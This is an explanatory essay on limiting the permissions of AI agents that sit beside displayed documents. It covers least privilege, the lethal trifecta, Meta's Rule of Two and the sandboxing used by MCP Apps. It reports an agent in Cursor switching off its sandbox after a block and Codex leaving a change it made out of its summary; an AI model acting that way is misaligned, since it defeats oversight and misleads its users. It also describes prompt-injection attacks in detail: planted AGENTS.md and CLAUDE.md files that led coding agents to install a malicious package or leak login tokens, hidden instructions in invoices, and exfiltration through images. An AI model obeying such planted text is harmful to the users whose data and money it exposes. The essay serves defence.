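# Permissions for AI agents embedded in displayed documents, and how unpatched vulnerabilities widen them

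## What an embedded agent is, and where it runs

An embedded agent is a language model that can take some actions and runs inside a document, inside the frame that displays it, or in the program beside it. Adobe's PDF software has one, and so do Word and Excel. The program that opens and draws the document is the host application, or host. Often the reader has no task for an agent. People open a lease or a budget just to look at it, and want nothing changed, sent or run. A document opened this way is display-only. An embedded agent's permissions are the rules about what the model may do. The host enforces them, so they are only as reliable as the host.

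### What happens when a document opens

A PDF holds text, fonts, images, form fields and sometimes small programs, and a spreadsheet holds formulas and links to other files. Before the reader sees anything, the host parses the file, which means reading the bytes and sorting them into objects such as paragraphs and tables. It then lays the objects out, working out where lines break and where images sit, and draws the result on the screen. This whole process is called rendering.

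Displaying a document runs the host's code on data that somebody else chose, and drawing a page can involve running a program. In *llama.ttf*, Willison describes a 60-megabyte font file that contains a small language model. The font's creator, Søren Fuglede Jørgensen, typed "Once upon a time" and a long row of exclamation marks, and the software that draws the letters displayed the marks as the continuation of a story. When Jørgensen copied the text out of the editor, the exclamation marks were still there, because the font had changed only how the text was drawn.

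The host normally runs with the permissions of the logged-in user, so it can open that person's files, connect to the network, and hold the tokens that prove the person's identity to online services. A document has none of this access itself, and document security mostly means preventing it from using the host's. An embedded agent makes that harder because it reads the document and can also use some of the host's access.

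### Three places for the agent

The most common arrangement is the host's own assistant, in a panel beside the page. According to Adobe (2026), the process in Acrobat AI Assistant starts when the reader clicks a button. Acrobat checks the reader's entitlement with Adobe's identity service and passes the document to an Adobe server, which extracts the text, caches it for 12 hours and sends it to a model that Microsoft hosts. The model returns an overview and some suggested questions. The model therefore runs remotely, and if the reader has opened a local file, clicking the button sends its contents off their machine. A filter checks the answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, but Adobe does not list instructions hidden in the document among the things it catches.

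Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, can use material from outside the open document. When a user types a request in Word, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the gateway to an organisation's mail, chats, calendars and files, and adds what it finds to the request. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot sends the expanded request to the language model, then processes the answer with more Graph look-ups, security and privacy checks, and command generation before returning it to the app.

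Copilot has the signed-in user's permissions, so it cannot open a file that the user could not open. This protects other people's data from the user but does little to protect the user's data from the document. When a user opens a page from a stranger, the assistant in the next panel can look through the user's own correspondence. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes a single on/off control over whether Copilot may draw on work data. Microsoft also offers agents with their own identity, which can reach only what people have shared with them. But Microsoft warns that, without guardrails, anyone who talks to such an agent may get answers based on the agent's full access, including content that not everyone in the conversation has the right to see.

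Several parties write the assistant's instructions. Microsoft writes a standing set, called the metaprompt, and the user writes the request. If the request is vague, the model may fill in details. Text from files can then go into the same prompt, so whoever wrote a file contributes to what the model reads, even without an account in the organisation. In Acrobat, an outsider can contribute more. A user can gather files into a collection called a PDF Space, set up a custom assistant for it and share both. Recipients get view-only rights, and their own chats about the collection then run through the owner's assistant.

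Companies that build a document viewer into their own product make these choices for their customers. Nutrient's *Introducing agentic document editing for web applications with AI Assistant* describes a viewer component with two ready-made agents, one that edits and a read-only one that answers questions. The developer who installs it writes the standing instructions, adds the company's procedures and sets a policy for each action. IDM's *Embedded Document Agent Targets Regulated Workflows* lists the three possible policies: the agent acts alone, it needs the user's confirmation, or it may not act. ServiceNow's *Smart documents AI agent* describes a narrower agent that works only inside ServiceNow's document viewer, where it summarises, drafts frequently asked questions and answers the user's questions. Its long-term memory and access by outside agents are off by default. Read-only agents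 are evidently an ordinary product option now, though these sources are vendors' descriptions of the settings, not tests of whether the settings work.

In another arrangement, the interface comes from outside the host, which displays it in a frame, a page within the page. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) announced an extension that lets a tool return a working interface instead of plain text. For example, a contract tool can show a PDF with highlighted clauses, let the user approve or flag each one, and send those choices to the model. The frame has few permissions of its own and acts by sending messages to the host, so it can do only what the host allows in the user's session. The model's instructions come from the host's maker and the user, but the tool's developer, who wrote the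 interface, can also influence the model because the interface can add text to the model's context.

The third possibility is to pack the model into the file. *llm.pdf*, a proof of concept on GitHub, does this using only a PDF. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists EvanZhouDev as the owner of the original project and dates it to March 2025. The build compiles llama.cpp, a program for running language models, into a restricted form of JavaScript, which PDF files can carry. It then writes the model into the file as a very long string of text. When the PDF opens in a reader that runs such scripts, the script runs the model.

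A model running inside a PDF is slow. Even one with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, needs about five seconds for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. At that rate, a 50-token question and a 50-token answer take more than eight minutes, and according to the project's own guidance, larger models will probably be unreasonably slow. The model has the same permissions that the PDF reader gives to any script in any document, so it can't access the user's mailbox or identity unless the PDF software provides that access. The file's author supplies the instructions and code and chooses the model, while the user can only type. The model adds little for an attacker, because an ordinary hand-written script in the same PDF would have the same access and run immediately. The assistant beside the page is a more serious concern because it has a capable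 model and the user's own permissions.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In the usual example, a recruiter's software passes each CV to a model for scoring, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the system.

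The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing similar is available for language models. A model predicts the next token from a single run of text, with no separate channel for instructions. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted part or training the model to give it less weight, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability. His argument rests on how current models work rather than on measurements, and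 a different design could weaken it, but it looks right for the assistants now in office software.

He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a component that has legitimate power and is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The term comes from a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* sets the story at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, where the operators had given it permission to write. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

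Hardy could not find a faulty line. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the licence. He thought the problem was that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the operators, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a key supplied by the customer, who had no key to the billing file.

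An assistant that reads a stranger's document with the user's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler. But the compiler could have kept its two authorities separate if given the means, whereas a model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is following, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". Hardy's remedy still works outside the model, because an agent without access to the mailbox cannot misuse it, however confused the agent gets. David C also relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule leaves an agent reading a PDF from an unknown sender with almost no privileges.

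### Granted and effective permissions

Granted permissions are the actions that the host's rules allow a document or agent to take. Effective permissions are the actions it can actually bring about, including through other components and through flaws. For example, Hardy's customer destroyed billing records without having permission to touch them.

The gap can arise without any attack. When a user adds a web page or a file in another format to a PDF Space, Acrobat converts it to PDF. Adobe notes that the copy does not keep the original's document-level permissions. The user can then share the collection through a public link, unless an administrator has disabled public sharing.

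A sandbox, the standard tool for limiting effective permissions, restricts which files, network addresses and functions the code inside it can reach. Sandboxes contain code well, but they do much less to control text that passes from a document inside the sandbox to a model outside it, because the assistant needs that text to work.

Egress is any path by which data leaves the host. Sending an email is an obvious path, but displaying an image can be one too. To show an image from an outside address, the host sends a request to that address, which can contain text that leaves with the request. An agent with no permission to send messages may therefore still have egress if the host loads images that appear in the agent's answers.

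### Flaws, and how they get numbers and scores

A latent vulnerability is a flaw in shipped software, whether or not anyone has found it. An unpatched vulnerability is a flaw for which no fix exists, or whose fix nobody has installed on the machine in question. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know of before the maker has a fix, and the most a user can do is avoid or switch off the affected feature. When a fix does exist, the user or the IT department has to install it. With an AI assistant, the vendor can repair the part that runs in its own data centre for everyone at once, but the PDF reader on a laptop stays open to attack until it gets the update.

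Some flaws allow a zero-click attack, which requires nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the software. For a document viewer, normal use includes opening documents from strangers.

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE number as a unique identifier for a specific vulnerability. Each number is public and consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. It lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the programme assign the numbers, ideally when they first make the flaw public, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. Unreported flaws have no number, so a host with few CVEs may be well built, or few people may have examined it.

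The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes version 3 scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The published base score measures severity rather than risk, so it does not reflect how likely an attack on a particular machine is or what else that machine holds. NVD provides a calculator for adjusting the score to local circumstances, which surely include an agent that sits beside the flawed component and has access to the user's mail.

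To display a page, a program needs to turn a file into a picture of text. Today that program may also contain undiscovered flaws and a model that can act under the reader's identity and connect to the network. How much should the program be able to do when the reader only wants to view a page, and how much can it do in practice?

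## What an agent needs when a document is only displayed

A reader doesn't need an agent to view a page, so an assistant beside a freshly opened document should have no permissions. When the reader asks for something, the assistant should get the permissions needed for that request.

Suppose an accounts clerk opens a supplier's PDF invoice and asks the assistant in the side panel for a summary. The host extracts the text, perhaps adds page images, and sends them to the model with the clerk's request. The model returns a few sentences covering the supplier, the amount, what it is for, and the due date, which the host shows in the panel. The invoice is still display-only, and the agent only has to summarize one file, because the clerk hasn't asked it to change, send or run anything.

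### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its current job requires. Lecture slides from UT Austin list it among the defences for AI agents, as a control that stops a successful injection from becoming a harmful action. A model with few permissions may still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, but it can't do much as a result.

For the clerk's request, the permissions work out like this:

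| Capability | What the summary needs | What a refusal costs | What an attacker gains from a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read this document | The text, and perhaps images of the pages | There is no summary | A chance to give the model instructions and slant the answer |
| Read other files | Nothing | The agent can't compare the invoice with the purchase order unless the clerk adds it | Contracts, prices, saved passwords and keys |
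| Keep memory | Nothing after the conversation ends | The clerk repeats any preferences next time | An instruction that stays active in later sessions |
| Load remote content | Nothing, if the invoice is complete | A linked logo may be missing | A way to send data out inside a web address |
| Call tools | Nothing | The agent can't look up an exchange rate or a company number | Whatever the tools can do |
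| Write | Only the answer in the panel | The clerk copies figures by hand | Altered files and records, or new settings for the agent itself |
| Act under the user's identity | Nothing | The agent can't approve, pay or reply | Payments and messages that seem to come from the clerk |

Only the first row is a clear yes. The refusals cause little inconvenience because the clerk can lift them one item at a time. If the clerk wants to know whether the invoice matches the purchase order, the clerk can add the purchase order, which gives the agent two files instead of a whole drive. The host can enforce the list by offering the model no other tools and by restricting where data may flow. A flaw in the host can still open a path that nobody authorized, as one in Excel did.

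Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes tests by Forever Security, a firm that monitors AI agents, on the small web browsers inside five coding assistants. In three of them (Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop), a single local page could read the rest of the disk once the developer had clicked on the page. On the firm's own machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. The vendors had loosened the usual browser rules so that the assistants could preview a project or read what a tab showed. Access to a whole drive would also be valuable to an attacker on an accounts clerk's machine, which has fewer developer keys than a programmer's but probably more bank details.

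Writing to memory sends nothing off the machine, but an instruction stored today can take effect next week, when the clerk has opened something else and given the agent access to more. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, describes a test in which a Google Drive document contained an instruction for ChatGPT to store a malicious memory, and the model refused. Zenity Labs classes that kind of refusal as a soft boundary, which relies on training and works most of the time. The host can avoid relying on such refusals by giving the summarising agent no memory to write to.

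For the identity row, the host does use the clerk's identity, as in Acrobat's entitlement check, but it can do so without giving the model any power to act as the clerk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions its holder has authority to take. The clerk can approve payments, but asking for a summary doesn't give the model that authority.

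### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Least privilege requires someone to think through each task. Two rules from 2025 offer a shortcut based on which capabilities an agent has at the same time.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. Because a model can't reliably distinguish instructions by their source, an attacker who gets text into its input can instruct it to fetch the private data and send it away. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

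The ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. Willison counts image loads, any other web request, and even a link that the user might click. He lists 17 cases in which researchers had shown this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send the data. The models could still follow planted instructions afterwards, but could no longer send data by that route.

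The clerk's invoice is untrusted content however long the company has known the supplier, because somebody else may have broken into the supplier's mail or altered the file on the way. The assistant also has private data if it can search the clerk's mailbox, and a way to send data out if the panel displays images from outside addresses. Both features look like ordinary conveniences, but an assistant with both combines all three. The permissions in the table allow neither mailbox searches nor outside images.

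The invoice is confidential, but its author already knows what it contains. A contract with a colleague's private comments in the margin is harder to protect, because the same file holds both the other side's text and the company's secrets. Only the agent's inability to send data out protects those secrets, so the host should show the summary as plain text, without images or live links.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes the trifecta as one of its models and changes the third part. It names three properties:

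- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three and can't move to a new session with a fresh context, the agent shouldn't run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

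Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that a spam message tries to hijack. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, by giving it no sensitive data, or by letting it send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. So a developer doesn't always have to remove a capability and can sometimes restrict it instead.

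The trifecta and Meta's rule differ when no data leaves. Suppose the assistant beside the invoice can also edit supplier records in the company's accounting system but can't contact anyone outside. The invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank account number. The trifecta isn't complete, because the agent can't send anything out, yet the next payment may go to a thief. Under Meta's rule, the agent has all three properties because it reads an untrusted invoice, has access to a sensitive system and can change that system's state, so it would need the clerk's approval. Willison (2025) accepts in *New prompt injection papers* that his trifecta covers only data theft, and that Meta's "changing state" adds the other damage that tools can do.

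Both rules are looser than least privilege. Summarizing the invoice uses only property A, so a developer could add mailbox search and still comply with the Rule of Two. That wouldn't help the clerk, and the mailbox would be safe only if the developer had found and blocked every way for data to leave. If the developer missed one, an attacker could steal the mail. With the table's permissions, the same mistake would expose only the invoice and what the clerk typed about it. Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute. As the invoice example shows, a developer should start with the permissions the task needs, then use the Rule of Two as a check.

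Much also depends on how people read the categories. An unsigned blog commentary, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. Its writer guesses that it doesn't, but thinks it should for agents that keep persistent notes. That seems right, because otherwise an agent with mailbox access and a memory could read the invoice and store the supplier's instruction while counting as having only two properties. A later session could send mail without opening any outside document and also count as having only two, even though the stored instruction came from outside.

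Changing sessions can also expose an agent to untrusted text. Say the clerk reads the summary and asks, "Have we paid this?" The answer is in the accounting system, which the summarising agent can't reach. Meta allows an agent to switch between permitted combinations if the switch prevents an attack from being completed. The simplest way to do that here is to start a new session with access to the accounting records but not the invoice. The clerk can type in the invoice number. If the host copies the summary across instead, the new session will contain text that the supplier may have influenced.

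None of these rules guarantees a truthful summary. A hidden line could make the model report the wrong due date, or tell the clerk that the purchasing department has confirmed new bank details. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the lower-consequence outcomes that its rule doesn't cover. That's fair for most documents, but a false answer about an invoice could lead to a payment to the wrong account. No permission list can remove this risk, because the agent has to read the file and write an answer to do its job. The clerk has to check the amount on the page, and the account number against the company's own records.

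### A text file that gives orders

An attacker's text can be in a file next to the document the reader opened, even if that file contains no program.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, which Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to give instructions to coding agents, tools that write and run code on their own. The operating system treats these files like any other plain text. The customer's file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it contained an instruction for OpenAI's Codex to install function-color, a known malicious software package. Forever Security's software stopped the installation.

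Nobody knew how the AGENTS.md file had got onto the computer. The researchers point out that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and can choose its name and contents. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the security news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this step, which delivered a harmless file as described. The check confirms that a website could have planted AGENTS.md, but it doesn't show that one did.

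The researchers then tested the agents, using the attacker's own document for Codex. Codex ignores such a file unless it trusts the folder, but it will trust Downloads if the user has worked there before. When the researchers started Codex in Downloads and gave it an arbitrary task, it altered its own settings and installed the package before turning to the task. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* puts the success rate at more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

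In a different attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, the researchers used a CLAUDE.md file, the equivalent of AGENTS.md, to ask the agent to save a settings change that would send its traffic, including the user's login token, to their server. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and often refuses if it looks wrong, but it made this one about half the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers also ran code within the same session. Clubic applies the one-half figure to the whole attack chain, while Help Net Security applies it to the settings change.

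The rates for Codex and Claude Code don't show which is safer, because the researchers gave them different files with different aims. The figures come from Forever Security itself, and Help Net Security gives percentages without the number of attempts. BleepingComputer checked the download but not the agents' behaviour. Even a much lower rate would be a serious problem when the attacker only needs to place a text file.

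Forever Security says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This is true in a narrow sense, just as Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in his compiler. But the makers decided which folders and files an agent should trust, and they can change that. Operating systems already refuse to run a program from the internet until the user approves it, and a coding agent could treat a downloaded instruction file the same way. Forever Security sells monitoring, so it benefits if customers believe that the vendors can't help. Its main advice is free, though. It tells users not to start a coding agent in Downloads, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on.

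NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related test in which a malicious software library wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. That is reasonable when the attacker's code is already running on the machine, but it doesn't settle how risky the Downloads case is, where the attacker may start with only a web page and a text file.

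The clerk's invoice may well be in the Downloads folder too. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent there at least some of the time. An office assistant that can read only the invoice can't open the other files. With access to the whole folder, it could read a stranger's instructions that nobody chose to show it, and with permission to write, it could save them so that they persist. Unlike a coding agent, an agent that summarises an invoice has no reason to read whole folders or run programs.

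### Whether a read-only agent is useful enough

One might object that an agent with so few permissions is hardly worth having, because it leaves most of the work to the user. It can describe an invoice, for example, but a clerk still has to file, match and pay it.

The products on sale suggest that an agent can be useful even if it can only read a document. Nutrient's announcement of its two agents, one for reading and one for editing, gives twelve sample commands from law, construction, finance and healthcare. At least six need only reading, including extracting the line items, totals and payment terms from an invoice, finding a door's dimensions on a floor plan and summarising a lab report. The others include filling in an expense form and blacking out bank account numbers. These are a vendor's examples rather than a record of use, but Nutrient wrote the announcement to promote the editing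 agent, so the list probably understates how much people want from reading alone.

When the clerk wants a form filled in, they can switch to the editing agent with a click, which also signals to the host that the document is no longer display-only. A developer could instead build one powerful agent that asks permission before each risky step, which Nutrient's settings also allow. That makes sense for editing, but it is a worse choice for reading because people get used to approving things. Weizman told Help Net Security that refusing to trust a project makes a coding assistant unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

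An agent that can change its own limits may do so. In Forever Security's test of Cursor, another coding assistant, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October. But a reading agent shouldn't have access to such a switch, and a host that keeps the two agents separate can leave it out of the reading agent.

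### Whether detection matters more than boundaries

Michael Bargury, co-founder and technology chief of the agent-security company Zenity, has a more serious objection. In remarks to *Fortune* relayed by People Matters, he compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of "Whac-a-Mole". Agents work for users, on their computers, and come across data that nobody explicitly gave them. He recommends assuming that agents will find sensitive material or interpret a request in an unwelcome way, and focusing on detecting this and responding quickly.

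*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) starts with a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that she is about to lose her job. Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see, but many can see far too much, through sites shared with the whole company, public links and old group memberships that nobody has reviewed. Bargury says his company has seen many cases in which agents revealed material information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He argues that companies built their permission systems for humans, and that agents don't get tired of searching the way humans do.

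Explicit limits can also fail. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite company policies meant to block this. Microsoft said it had addressed the issue.

But Bargury was talking about agents that search a whole company's files, where an administrator has to find every document with the wrong permissions. Correcting them one by one is hopeless when there are thousands. An agent summarizing an invoice needs only that invoice, so the host can give it that one file and refuse the rest without knowing which of them are sensitive.

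Detection also comes too late for some harm. Once the clerk's mail has gone to an outside address, an alert helps with the clean-up but doesn't bring the mail back. Zenity, Bargury's company, says much the same in a blog post that puts hard boundaries first and guardrails second, and says that "detection after exfiltration is not security". Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, also treats guardrails as an extra layer, not the first control, because they are statistical and attackers can get past them.

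A filter that detects malicious text before the model acts would be early enough, but the evidence for such filters is poor. Willison describes a study in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules). Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human participants in a prize competition defeated all 12. The study is a strong reason not to rely on a filter to screen the invoice. It is less relevant to Bargury's proposal to monitor what agents do.

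Such monitoring is useful, and Forever Security found the planted AGENTS.md this way. It works better on an agent with narrow permissions. When an assistant can search a clerk's entire mailbox, a theft may look like another search, but if its job is to summarise one invoice, any attempt to open a second file is a reason to stop it.

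## How browsers and chat programs confine embedded interfaces

Suppose the clerk opens the supplier's invoice in a chat program. The company has bought an invoicing tool that includes a viewer, a small web page for showing invoices, which the chat program displays in a frame. One outsider wrote the viewer and another wrote the invoice, and both appear beside a conversation that may be confidential. Browsers have handled a similar problem for years, because shops embed payment forms and newspapers embed advertisements that other companies wrote. Chat programs use the same browser controls for their frames and add their own rules.

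### Four browser controls

A page's origin is the protocol, host name and port in its address. The browser stops scripts from one origin from reading the content, cookies or stored data of a page from another. If the viewer and the chat program have different origins, the viewer can't read the conversation. It can still run programs, contact other servers and send messages to the page around it through the browser's postMessage function. The code that receives those messages determines what they can do.

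The page that creates a frame can restrict it further with the sandbox attribute. If the attribute is empty, the framed page can't run scripts or submit forms, and the browser gives it an origin that matches no other page's. The embedding page can lift individual restrictions by adding tokens. W3Schools' *HTML &lt;iframe&gt; sandbox Attribute* lists tokens such as allow-scripts, allow-forms and allow-top-navigation, which lets the frame replace the whole page in the tab. The attribute doesn't limit network requests, so even a frame without scripts can load an image from any server.

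The sandbox token allow-same-origin has a misleading name, because it lets the framed page keep the origin of its own address rather than take the host's. This is harmless to the host if the two origins differ. But if the framed page is served from the host's origin and scripts are also allowed, the page's script can reach the outer page, remove the sandbox attribute from its own frame and reload without restrictions.

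An embedded page whose sandbox has both the `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin` tokens can remove that sandbox if it shares an origin with the outer page. According to a comment in the bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the shared origin is required, and Mozilla warns developers who combine the tokens. Rocket Validator, a service that checks web pages, incorrectly implies that the removal works from any origin, but the script must first reach the outer page. Biome's *noUnsafeIframeSandbox (HTML)*, a rule in a code-checking program, reports the combination as an error. That's a sensible default for a checker, but the combination can be safe, and chat programs on the web rely on it.

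A Content Security Policy (CSP) lists the addresses from which a page may load content and to which its scripts may connect, with separate entries for images, scripts, fonts and script connections. The browser blocks requests to any other address before they leave the machine, so a page can't send data out by requesting an image from an unlisted server. CSP doesn't stop data from going to a listed address, and a listed site may forward it, as happened in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also doesn't cover ordinary links that the user clicks.

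Permissions Policy controls browser features such as the camera, the microphone and the user's location. A site sets the policy in a header, a line of settings that the server sends with the page, and can give a particular frame access to a feature with the `allow` attribute. The World Wide Web Consortium's *Permissions Policy* specification gives examples in which a frame from another origin can't use the location feature unless the embedding page allows it. An empty list in the header switches a feature off for the page and every frame inside it. The policy doesn't limit what the frame displays or the ordinary network requests it makes; CSP controls those requests.

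A permissive embedding page can remove most of this protection. CodePen (2025), a site where programmers share small demonstrations, published the list of features that it allows in Chrome for frames running its users' code. The list has more than fifteen features, including the camera, the microphone, screen capture, reading the clipboard and Chrome's built-in language model. The browser still asks the visitor before allowing some of these, such as the camera. Such a long list is reasonable for a site where people try out code, but not for an invoice viewer.

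### How an MCP App opens

MCP Apps, the extension that lets a tool return an interface, applies these controls to chat programs. Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the proposal with the creators of MCP-UI, an earlier project, and Model Context Protocol published it in November 2025. It became the protocol's first official extension on 26 January 2026, when Model Context Protocol declared it ready for production. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, set out the rules. For the clerk's invoice, the process runs like this:

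1. The invoicing tool's server sends the chat program a list of its tools. The entry for the tool that shows invoices includes an address beginning with `ui://`, which identifies the viewer.
2. The chat program fetches the viewer's HTML from the server. It can do this before anyone uses the tool, which leaves time to inspect the page.
3. The clerk asks to see the invoice and the model calls the tool. The chat program draws the viewer in a sandboxed frame.
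4. The viewer and the chat program exchange a greeting. The chat program then passes on the tool's input and its result, which contains the invoice.
5. When the clerk clicks on something, the viewer can send further requests, for example to call another tool or open a link. The chat program notifies the viewer before closing it.

The messages use JSON-RPC, a text format in which each request has a method name, some parameters and a number that links it to its reply. They all pass through the chat program, which can check, log or refuse them.

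If the chat program is itself a web page, it has to use two frames, one inside the other. The outer frame holds a relay page, called the sandbox proxy, which loads the viewer into the inner frame with the right CSP and passes messages in both directions. The proxy must have both allow-scripts and allow-same-origin. To make this combination safe, Salomon and colleagues also require the proxy to have a different origin from the chat program. If a developer served the proxy from the chat program's own origin, a script in the frame might reach the conversation and the clerk's session.

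The two-frame rule applies only to web pages. A desktop chat program can display the viewer in a single sandboxed frame, and its maker has to separate that frame from the rest of the program. The coding assistants that Forever Security tested were also desktop software, so this separation needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

Interfaces from different tools may also need protection from each other. Unless a server requests its own origin (web address), the chat program uses a default one, typically one for each conversation, so two interfaces in the same conversation could share stored data. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* describes how to get a separate origin in Claude, which derives it from a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the server's address.

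Inspecting the viewer in advance also has a limit, because the chat program receives the HTML at the start but the invoice arrives later, with the tool's result. If the viewer's code inserts the supplier's text into the page as HTML instead of plain text, a script hidden in the invoice could run, because the default CSP allows scripts written directly into the page. The supplier would then have all of the frame's permissions.

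### Which addresses and features the frame can use

The server declares the outside addresses that its interface needs in four lists, and the chat program turns them into a CSP:

| List | What it covers | If it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| `connectDomains` | Servers that the frame's scripts may contact | No outside connections |
| `resourceDomains` | Sources of images, scripts, stylesheets, fonts and media | Nothing loads from outside |
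| `frameDomains` | Sites that the interface may show in frames of its own | No further frames |
| `baseUriDomains` | Addresses that the page may use as the starting point for its relative links | Only the frame's own origin |

A server can use a separate `permissions` field to request access to the camera, the microphone and the user's location, and the ability to write to the clipboard. The chat program may refuse any of these, and a server that leaves the field out requests none.

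The chat program may be stricter than the lists but never looser. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, this prevents data theft "to undeclared servers". But the tool's developer writes the lists, so a dishonest developer can declare their own server. Salomon and colleagues recommend, but don't require, that the chat program warn users about outside addresses. The lists work better against a third party, such as a supplier whose script has got into an honest developer's viewer.

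Even when all four lists are empty, the frame may still be able to send data to the tool's developer. It can call a tool on its own server and put data in the request, which the chat program forwards. Sending a displayed invoice this way reveals little, since the server already has the invoice, but the frame could also send anything the clerk types into it.

Developers who do declare an address may also run into CORS, a browser mechanism that lets a server specify which origins may read its replies. CORS can't replace CSP, because for simple requests the browser sends the data before it withholds the reply, so an attacker who runs the receiving server still gets the data.

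### What the chat program must do, and what it may skip

Salomon and colleagues use the usual vocabulary of technical standards, in which "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. Much of what would protect the clerk is optional:

| Subject | Required of the chat program | Recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandboxed frame, with a separate origin if the chat program is a web page | Further restrictions |
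| Network | Blocking every undeclared address | Warning the user about declared ones, or refusing them |
| Tool calls from the frame | Rejecting calls to tools that the server reserves for the model | Asking the user before forwarding other calls |
| Text sent to the model | No consent step | Asking before a message enters the chat, and showing the user any background text |
| Camera, microphone, location, clipboard | No duty to grant them | Granting what the interface requests |

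By default, both the model and the embedded interface can call a server's tools, but the server can reserve a tool for either one. The interface can call tools only on its own server, but that server may be able to approve invoices as well as show them. If the developer hasn't reserved the approval tool for the model, the chat program may forward the interface's call without asking the user.

Leaving consent optional makes sense when an interface calls a tool for something harmless, such as refreshing a chart or loading the next page of results, because a prompt for each click would soon train people to approve everything. That doesn't justify forwarding a payment approval without asking the user, and a chat program could easily treat the two kinds of call differently.

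Messages to the model are a bigger worry. An interface can add a message to the chat. Salomon and colleagues define that message as having the user's role, and they recommend that the chat program keep that role. The model then receives the interface's text as if the user had typed it. This is worse than an ordinary prompt injection because the chat program has mislabelled the text. An interface can also supply background text for the model's later turns, which the chat program may show to the user but doesn't have to.

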